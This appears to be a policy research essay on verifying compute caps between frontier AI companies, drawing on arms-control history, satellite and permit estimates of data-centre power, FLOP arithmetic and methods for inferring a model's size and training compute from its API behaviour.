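They test the idea on three sets of negotiations, including those with Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. The US was backing plots against him at the time, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with the plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden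 weapons, and the US invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, Britain's stocks of war material ran dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because it depended on other countries not knowing how low its stocks were.

The negotiators of the INF Treaty resolved a dispute over inspections. In the early 1980s the US demanded inspections anytime, anywhere, and the Soviets refused. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit US plants working on stealth technology, and the CIA recommended giving up inspections altogether. In the second round the US asked for access to only one production site and proposed a scanner at its gate. The Soviet leadership concluded that its generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence.

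These cases are good evidence that officials turned down deals because they feared inspectors, since many of the documents record this. They are weaker evidence that this fear is the *main* reason arms control is rare. Coe and Vaynman point out that the three arms races account for almost 40% of all military spending in two centuries, but this measures the size of the races, not how often fear of inspectors decided the outcome. In Iraq, the US wanted Saddam gone, and it is unclear whether proof of disarmament would have satisfied it. The INF breakthrough came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow, and in her own book, Vaynman puts more weight on such political changes.

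### The AI equivalents

| Method | Treaty | Nearest equivalent between AI companies | What the rival still can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | SALT I | Satellite images of data centres; tests of a rival's released models | What the chips are computing; models that stay inside the company |
| Data exchange and notifications | New START | Notice of a large training run, with its date and planned size | Whether the notice is true and complete |
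| On-site inspection | New START | Outside evaluators with desks in the company | Anything the company keeps from them |
| Permanent monitors | INF Treaty | Monitoring devices on the chips or at the data centre | Work on chips somewhere else |
| No verification | Biological Weapons Convention | A promise to stay out of a line of research | Everything |

Rivals could introduce notifications fairly quickly, because notifications need no new technology. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before it trains a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the computing power confirms the notice before granting access. The confirmation checks the developer's notice, as an arms inspection checks a country's declaration. This check works less well for the largest developers, because Google, Meta and xAI own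 many of their data centres and would be confirming their own notices. The Board also warns that developers could rent capacity in another country.

AI companies could easily copy the promise in SALT I not to hide anything from satellites. They could promise, for example, not to disguise what a site is for, or not to close the accounts that a competitor uses for ordinary testing. Such a promise would not itself limit AI, but it would make every other limit easier to check, and a company that broke it would look as if it had something to hide.

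Companies also face the trade-off between transparency and security. Evaluators who can confirm the size of a training run will probably see the methods behind it too, and the UN panel warns that even the location or capacity of a company's computers could reveal strategic information. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment are an early example of this trade-off.

Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that reports only whether the state is complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, but both sides have to trust the third party to report a breach and keep everything else secret. Iraq had good reason not to trust the UN inspectors. An AI company might have similar doubts about an evaluator whose staff could work for a competitor a year later.

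Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, expects countries with few nuclear weapons, such as those in South Asia, to find it harder to allow monitoring without weakening their security. A country with twenty missiles loses a lot if inspectors reveal where five of them are. Frontier developers are in a similar position, because each probably has only a few large training runs in progress, and details of one could reveal much of its plan for the year.

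### Where the comparison fails

Promises to destroy or lock away a finished model are much harder to check than promises about the hardware that trained it, because a company could delete the model's weights in front of an inspector and keep a copy on another machine. INF Treaty inspectors could watch workers cut up a missile and know that it was gone. Coe and Vaynman similarly expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar power.

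Governments also use spies, whether or not a treaty allows it, and a treaty can give inspectors a legal right of entry. A company that spied on a competitor would break the law. It could get a right to inspect only by contract, and competition lawyers would worry about rivals showing each other their production plans.

Weapons also change more slowly than AI models. New START's twice-yearly figures were good enough for missiles that stay in service for decades, but an AI company could train and release a new model between two reports. It can also change a released model without renaming it, so the check would apply to a version that customers no longer use.

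Arms control is also harder when a technology has peaceful uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma of states that want to limit competition over a technology but keep its civilian benefits. In the 1920s the great powers failed to limit air forces partly because factories for commercial aircraft could switch to making bombers, and nobody could draw a clear line around the civilian industry. Data centres that both train models and serve customers pose the same problem, and the companies depend on the income from those customers.

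Any frontier developer can open an account with a competitor and test its released models, whereas the Soviet Union could not buy an American missile and test it. The Cold War comparison therefore understates how well rivals can check promises about released products.

### The case for the nuclear comparison

People who defend the comparison usually start with the hardware. Controls on nuclear weapons concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium because these are scarce and physical, few plants can make them, and nobody can build a bomb without them. Advanced chips resemble them in all these respects. On this view, it doesn't matter much that software can be copied freely, because a copied recipe for a bomb is also harmless without the material. The argument is strong for training, which needs huge numbers of chips in one place or closely linked, but weaker for running a finished model,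 which takes far fewer.

Defenders can also point out that the US and the Soviet Union started from a worse position than AI companies do. The two countries had no shared courts and were preparing for war with each other. Most frontier developers operate in one country, with a free press, public building permits and staff who change employers. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to find arms control easier with each other than with closed ones. Writers for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences credit past agreements with reducing the risk of nuclear conflict and limiting some areas of competition, and no treaty needed perfect verification to achieve those results.

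Rivals can also reach agreements while they doubt each other. Vaynman argues that governments sign nothing when they are sure of an opponent's bad faith, but become willing to risk an agreement with intrusive monitoring when they become less sure. Altman and Brockman's complaint that they don't know what standards other companies follow may describe this uncertainty.

The defenders' case is weaker on timing. In late 1983, the US Defense Department asked a national laboratory for ways to monitor factory gates, and the INF Treaty followed four years later. The American Academy paper accepts that agreements with effective verification take time and political commitment. AI companies that want to limit something hidden would have to develop ways to check it well before they sign. A pact wanted within months would have to limit things that competitors can already count from outside, which for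 training means buildings, chips and electricity.

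## Watching data centres, chips and power: what outsiders can tell about compute caps

Data centres are easier to count than chips or power use, because a building with 100,000 AI chips is hard to mistake for a warehouse. Outsiders can combine satellite images with permits, grid records, chip sales and company accounts. This evidence is much better for checking a cap on a company's total computing capacity than a cap on the computing it uses for one model.

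### Where the evidence comes from

The best-documented public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. According to its *Methodology*, its analysts look for cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs, and the best commercial ones show the individual fans on a cooling unit.

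Permits provide some of the missing information. In the US, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel generators pollute, and the application often gives the number of generators, the address and the owner. But some local governments don't put these documents online, and companies change their plans after filing them.

Electricity supply can also help outsiders spot large data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) notes that public satellite images already show the power lines to aluminium smelters, which need about as much electricity as a large data centre. Some grid operators also announce big new customers. But many developers now plan to generate their own power, and Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of gas capacity planned for this purpose.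 Anyone monitoring only grid requests would miss these plants, although the air permits required for gas turbines could reveal them.

Outsiders can check what they see at data centres against total chip sales. Analysts express this total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the performance of a mixed stock of chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the world total in January 2026. Epoch AI had derived it from financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact sales figures are often secret.

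Company accounts can also help, but they need interpretation. Anthropic described its computing contracts in the prospectus for its share sale. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) took its total from that prospectus, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion.

A rival can buy better information than the public gets. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies its own model of data-centre activity.

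### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so outsiders can get a good estimate of a data centre's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, then uses the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat they can remove. Dividing this by a factor that allows for other sources of heat gives the *IT power*, the power available to the computing hardware. At one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity in a permit.

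If Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it uses a more reliable method, multiplying that number by the power each chip needs. It usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

Epoch AI could compare its cooling estimate with the true capacity in two cases, and both estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of a reference figure. That range makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI tuned it on the same reference data, and some of the reference figures are themselves estimates. Epoch AI's broader finding that about 80% of its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value is more useful.

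Another comparison comes from Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by xAI, now called SpaceXAI. SpaceX leased it to Anthropic in May 2026, and CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal* gives its capacity as 300 MW, with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. Epoch AI had put it at 278 MW in February 2025, which is 7% lower, but the two figures are 15 months apart and may not cover the same equipment.

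Outsiders can make larger mistakes when they estimate a data centre's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI once mistook condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of chips.

These are the five largest sites by IT power in the latest figures from Epoch AI, with the power per H100-equivalent worked out from them:

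| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 845 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,268 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 809 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 878 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 827 |

New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because Amazon uses its own chips there. It would therefore use up more of a cap set in megawatts than Abilene would, but less of a cap set in FLOP.

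The figures also change quickly. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. The latest figure is almost a third higher, perhaps only because SpaceXAI has switched on more equipment. Analysts can also disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach 1 GW, but SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

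### From megawatts to FLOP

Suppose satellite images show a site with 150 MW of IT power, and a rival wants to know how large a model its owner could train there.

1. **Chips.** An H100 uses 700 W itself, but its server and network equipment need power too. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. Adding Epoch AI's 14% for other computing equipment makes it about 1.5 kW, so 150 MW is enough for 100,000 chips.
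2. **Speed.** Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which makes 10²⁰ for the site.
3. **Utilisation.** Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. If they reach 35% of their top speed on average, the site does 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
4. **Time.** Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the site can do about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

At this rate the company would pass a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

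| What changes | FLOP in 90 days | Days to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 33 |
| True power is 1.4 times lower | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 46 |
| True power is 1.4 times higher | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 24 |
| Utilisation is 20% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 58 |
| Utilisation is 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 23 |
| Only half the site works on the model | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 66 |
| Chips are as efficient as those at Abilene | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 18 |

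The total is about 0.6 × 10²⁶ if all the low values are right, and about 10²⁷ if all the high ones are. Both extremes are unlikely, but an outsider who knows only the power could believe either that the company was well within the cap or that it had used about ten times the allowed compute.

The parties could remove one uncertainty by defining how a cap counts operations. An H100 does twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier training uses 8-bit numbers. Without a shared definition, two honest companies could report counts that differ by a factor of two for the same training run.

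### What the images don't show

Colossus 1 has both trained models and answered customers, which look alike from outside. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, xAI had promoted it as a site for competing at the frontier, and Anthropic took it over mainly to relieve limits on its customers' use of Claude. (Equipment inside a data centre might be able to tell the two kinds of work apart.)

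Financial accounts help a little in checking compute caps. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with at most 27% going to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use combined. Anthropic does not disclose the split among those three, and a half-year total for the whole company doesn't show whether the money went to one large training run or a hundred small experiments.

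Outsiders often don't know whose work is running, either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI says the arrangement for any particular data centre is often secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) marks the user of that Google site as "speculative". Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the software company Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2, but not how much computing power each gets, so if the site's power use jumped, a rival wouldn't know which of them was responsible.

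A company may also split one training run across several sites, which an outsider looking for one huge site running at full capacity could miss. This is difficult. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes growing success in training across many smaller clusters.

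A company can split a training run to stay below a cap. It might stop at 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, save the model weights and begin a "new" run from them a week later. It could also use a large model to write training text for another model and leave that compute out of the second model's total. A careful rule would count all the compute that went into the finished model, but the evidence for that total is in the company's own records.

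### A cap on total capacity

Outsiders can check a cap on a company's computing capacity to within a margin of error, so this promise is Estimable. Chips and buildings stay in place for years, and outsiders can estimate capacity without knowing what the chips are doing.

Outside estimates are more likely to catch large breaches of a cap than small ones. Suppose that Epoch AI's errors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, with overestimates and underestimates equally likely, and that rivals raise an alarm only when an estimate is more than 1.4 times the cap. A company exactly at the cap then has a 10% chance of setting off a false alarm. The chance of an alarm rises to 28% for a company 20% over the cap, 60% for one 50% over and 91% for one at double the cap.

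In the earlier example with d = 0.9 and T − R = 2, a false-alarm rate of 10% a month means that deterring a breach requires at least a 52% chance of catching it. The estimates would deter a company from going 50% over the cap but not 20% over, although the smaller breach would probably also gain it less. The calculation assumes that errors in the estimates are independent from month to month, but an analyst who misjudges a site's cooling will repeat the mistake every month. An honest company wrongly flagged this way would stay under suspicion until it showed its rivals a chip count.

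Missing sites are a bigger problem than mistakes about known ones. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody tries to hide them. Below that size, a site's cooling equipment starts to look like that of a hospital or a hotel. The 10 MW limit rests on one study, in which a classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the ones below.

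A hidden site of that size would need about eleven months to reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would matter little. Competitors in the same country probably have more reason to worry about secret leases than secret buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that *own* them. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of the compute they use, so a cap on owned chips would miss it. Checking a cap on used chips would depend on contracts that outsiders can't read.

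Rivals would have some warning of a breach because the building work is visible. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes the largest sites as going from empty land to operation in under two years. But the last step, getting the chips running, can be fast. In Epoch AI's records, Colossus 2 had no working chips on 8 September 2025 and 280,000 H100-equivalents on 19 October. A company can also replace old chips with better ones inside a finished building. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so a cap in megawatts would allow more compute every year.

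The greater weakness of a capacity cap is that it limits a company's total computing power, not the share used for training. It restricts a company that wants to serve more customers, but lets a company move chips from customers to training if it can bear the lost revenue. Companies short of computing power, as Anthropic says it is, would have a strong commercial reason to refuse a cap.

### A cap on a single run

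A cap on one training run is closer to what the companies want to limit, but they can't measure how much computing a run uses from outside the data centre. The images give only a maximum, since a run can't use more computing than its sites could supply. If that maximum is below the cap, the company must be complying.

For frontier developers, the maximum is far too high to be useful. Under the same assumptions, all of Colossus 2 would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 54 hours. Abilene could do about 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, so satellite images could show that a 90-day run there stayed under a cap only if the cap were higher than that.

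Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, all of which Abilene can exceed in 90 days. One of the proposals also limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP, which outsiders would find even harder to check because the runs are so much smaller.

A cap on a single run is therefore Checkable with access. Rivals may still estimate the size of a run from the released model, but that is a different kind of evidence. A notice from the developer would also help, because outsiders could at least check whether the site it named had enough power for the run it described.

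### Why better algorithms weaken both caps

Engineers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations, so a cap fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP allows stronger models every year.

Estimates of how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient differ widely. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that the compute needed to match an early image-recognition model had halved every 16 months. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed halved every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would halve the compute needed every 6 months.

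| Estimate | Halving time | After two years, a 10²⁶ run is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 14 months | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Ho and colleagues, middle | 8 months | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| Amodei | 6 months | 16 × 10²⁶ |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5 months | 28 × 10²⁶ |

All of these predate the current generation of models. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so their figures also leave out most of what companies gain from post-training.

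The parties could lower the cap every year to make up for this, but then it would apply to smaller sites, which are harder to find. A site with 10,000 H100s, which is near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect, can do 10²⁵ FLOP in 33 days. Once algorithms are ten times as efficient, that would be enough to train a model as good as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. Based on the estimates of Ho and colleagues, that efficiency gain would take 27 months, with a range of 17 months to almost four years.

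A cap on a company's total computing capacity would be somewhat more effective here than a cap on single runs. Researchers need computing power to test new methods, so a company with fewer chips would probably find improvements more slowly, whereas a cap on single runs would let it run as many small experiments as it liked. It is hard to say how much slower the company would be, because nobody outside it knows how much of its progress comes from its experiments and how much from the ideas behind them.

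Equal caps also don't ensure equally strong models, because algorithms differ. If two companies both stopped at 10²⁶ FLOP, the one with better algorithms would have the stronger model, and its rivals would probably find out how much stronger only after the release. If the companies had to agree on how far to lower the cap for the next year, the one that knew most about the latest methods would have the most to gain from understating how good they are.

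## Estimating a rival's training run from its released model

Once a company sells access to a model, rivals that couldn't see the training run can still try to estimate how much compute it used. They can time the model's answers, compare its price with those of other models and test what it can do.

Most of these estimates end in the same formula, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives as a rule of thumb:

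**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the individual numbers in the model weights. For each token in training, the chips do about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to adjust the weights. Many models are *mixtures of experts*, which send each token through only some of their parameters, and only these active parameters count. To estimate the total number of operations, a rival therefore needs the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. Outsiders have several ways to estimate the first, but almost no direct evidence of the second.

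### What developers publish

Some developers publish both the parameter count and the number of training tokens. Meta reported that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the training run took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also the figure in Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*.

OpenAI did not publish how many chips it used to train GPT-4 or how long the run took, so Epoch AI relied on secondhand reports of both to estimate the training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch labels its estimates by their 90% margin of error, which is a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". The GPT-4 estimate is labeled Speculative, which, taken literally, gives a 90% range of 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The label reflects whichever of compute, parameters and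 training data is least certain, so the range for compute alone may be narrower.

An uncertain estimate can also depend on another. Inflection said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection had reported 10²⁵ FLOP for its previous model, and Inflection-2.5 beat that model on a range of tests, so Epoch AI used 10²⁵ FLOP instead.

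The most precise estimates depend on what the developer reports. A company that had broken a limit could understate the number of training tokens, and even someone with the model weights would find that hard to disprove.

### From speed to size

To produce one token, the chips have to read all the active parameters from memory, so memory speed limits how many active parameters a model can have at a given answering speed. If a rival times a model's answers at 100 tokens a second and knows how fast the chips' memory is, it can estimate the most active parameters the model could have.

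1. **Memory.** An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second. A server with eight of them reads 26.8.
2. **Size.** At 100 tokens a second for one user, the server can read at most 268 gigabytes per token. If each parameter takes up one byte, the model has at most 268 billion active parameters.
3. **Compute.** If the company trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 268 billion × 30 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

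The rival measured only the speed. It guessed the type and number of chips, the bytes per parameter and the training tokens, and the result changes in proportion to each guess:

| What changes | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 268 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Each parameter takes up half a byte | 536 billion | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
| The chips produce two tokens per reading of memory | 536 billion | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
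| 72 chips share the work | 2.4 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁶ |
| The model is a third of the maximum size | 89 billion | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 trillion training tokens | 268 billion | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 trillion training tokens | 268 billion | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

The first three changes are engineering techniques that break the limit. Companies can store parameters with less precision, which saves memory. They can have a small model draft the next few tokens and the large one check them all in one pass (speculative decoding). They can also spread a model over many linked chips, though communication between the chips takes some time.

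The model's true size can also be far below the maximum, because the chips have to read each customer's conversation as well as the parameters, and a company may choose to serve many customers slowly rather than a few quickly.

Prices can narrow the range a little, because large models cost more to run. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) combined price and speed to estimate the size of GPT-4o. In December 2024, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo reached at most 55 tokens a second and cost $30. Using a model of what it costs to run a system of GPT-4's size on rented chips, Erdil guessed that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, but warned that this could easily be off by a factor of 2. The estimate also relies on GPT-4 having 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has never confirmed.

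Price also reflects what customers will pay, and it changes quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the price of a given level of test performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Smaller models and cheaper ways of running them both contributed, so a low price doesn't show which a company has achieved. A very high price is probably better evidence of a model's size. According to the technical notes in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input to GPT-4.5 as for input to GPT-4o, and 10 times as much for output, which fits other signs that GPT-4.5 was unusually large.

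### Measuring size through the API

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the exact *hidden size* of several closed OpenAI models. Hidden size is the length of the list of numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next. For two older models it was 1,024 and 2,048, and recovering both cost less than $20. Finlayson and two colleagues reached a similar result at about the same time. Both teams used detailed information about word probabilities that the APIs then gave to customers.

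Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Even without those changes, the method would have given a rival only part of the answer. It revealed the hidden size, which tends to rise with the number of parameters, but not the number of layers, which also affects the parameter count.

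In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated model size from response times and the few probabilities that more restricted APIs still return. They tested the method on open models, whose true size is known. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the average error in the parameter count was about 53% when the method started from the correct hidden size, and about 65% when it had to estimate the hidden size too. But their largest model had only 30 billion parameters, and they hadn't tested the timing step on varied commercial systems. A typical measurement took about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $2 million at $5 per million tokens. A frontier developer could afford that, but its competitor would probably notice the unusual usage.

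The companies had good security reasons to close these channels. Rivals that wanted to check each other could agree to reopen one, but they would have to either let every other customer use it too or set up a private one.

### Counting what a model has memorised

A larger model can store more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this to estimate a model's size from its answers to 1,400 questions, ranging from common knowledge to the founding years of little-known institutions and the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists. A model can't reason its way to such answers, so better training methods should help much less than they do on ordinary tests. Among 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then used this relationship to estimate the size of closed models from their scores.

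The 90% margin of error is a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than 1 trillion parameters.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) puts a lower bound on a model's size by testing how well it continues fragments of 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. On 16 open mixture-of-experts models, every bound was valid, but the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

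The two methods give quite different pictures of the same closed models:

| Model | Nikolić: at least | Li: estimate (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion (0.5 to 5.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 766 billion (240 billion to 2.5 trillion) |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion (0.3 to 3.4) |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion (0.7 to 6.9) |

These results are consistent, because the bounds are all below the estimates. But GPT-4.1 is somewhat larger than Opus 4.6 by Li's figures, and one-seventh the size by Nikolić's underlying point estimates. A rival using both methods couldn't be sure which model was larger.

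A company could also change the size estimate without changing the size of its model. Li's estimates for successive versions of Claude Opus (answering without extended reasoning) fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the drop to the later versions refusing to answer more often, not to smaller models. A developer could train its model to decline obscure questions for an honest reason, such as preventing invented facts, and the model would still look smaller.

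These methods estimate total parameters, but the compute formula needs active ones. The ratio of total to active parameters differs greatly among the open models that Nikolić tested. It is about 6 for ERNIE 4.5 (300 billion total, 47 billion active) and about 27 for Qwen3-Next (80 billion total, 3 billion active). If GPT-5.5's ratio lies between these and OpenAI trained it on 30 trillion tokens, Li's range for its size implies between 1.0 × 10²⁵ and 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if the guess about tokens were exactly right, that range would be too wide to show whether OpenAI had stayed under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

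Li's questions may be more useful for counting training runs than for measuring them. When two separately trained models both get an obscure question wrong, they almost never give the same wrong answer, but versions built on the same weights often do. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer in 56% of such cases. For each pair of consecutive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the share was below 10%, which suggests that OpenAI had trained a new model or changed the old one substantially. The evidence is thin, since each of these comparisons rests on 11 to 48 shared mistakes, and outsiders can't confirm the result. They can partly check one case, in which Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer to eight of the nine questions that both got wrong, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as a post-training update.

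### Why a better model may have used less compute

A rival could also estimate training compute from a model's test scores, without estimating its size. Epoch AI does this when it has little other evidence. It plots the test scores of models whose training compute is known, fits a curve for each test, and reads off the compute that would normally produce a closed model's scores. It tries to use only models trained with similarly efficient methods, because better methods raise scores without more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to put scores from many tests on a single scale. This makes models easier to compare, but a rival still has to convert ability into compute.

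Estimating training compute from a model's capabilities failed badly in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5, released that August, had very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Every earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the old trend would have required 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining compute.

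Epoch AI attributes the reversal to a change in post-training. Until about September 2024, companies typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Then they learned to train *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and extra post-training became much more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, a developer could match it with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

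The tenfold figure is rough, as Epoch AI says, and the comparison of the two models is also an outside estimate. Still, it shows that estimates of training compute based on a model's ability could be far off. If the companies had agreed in early 2025 to use no more compute on a training run than GPT-4.5 had taken, an analyst who judged runs by test scores would have accused OpenAI of breaking the limit with GPT-5, even though GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5.

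A rival could also miss a broken compute cap if the model's test scores were disappointing. GPT-4.5 was very expensive to train, but Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

Even if a company's methods don't change, extra compute has only a small effect on its model's test scores. Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, doubling the compute would add about 3.6 points. But Li found that open models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month on the same test. By this rough comparison, a company that secretly doubled its compute would look like an honest one whose methods were about two months ahead.

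A company can also raise a model's score after training by letting it reason for longer. When Li turned on the reasoning mode of DeepSeek V4 Pro, its score on the obscure questions rose by 17 points. On Li's scale, that gain is equivalent to having 12 times as many parameters, though the weights were the same. Most models gained much less, and some scored lower.

### Compute that model size doesn't show

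Companies now often train a smaller model on far more text than would minimize the training cost of reaching the same ability, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Erdil cites Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, which both have 70 billion parameters. Meta trained the first on about 2 trillion tokens and the second on about 15 trillion, which took more than seven times the compute. A rival that measured only the models' size could not have detected this difference.

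The formula doesn't cover post-training, which adds no parameters. Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months. Epoch AI doubted that such growth could last much more than a year, but a rival can no longer assume that post-training is too small to matter. The main visible effect of post-training is a more capable model, but a better method would have the same effect, so a rival can't tell from capability alone how much compute was used.

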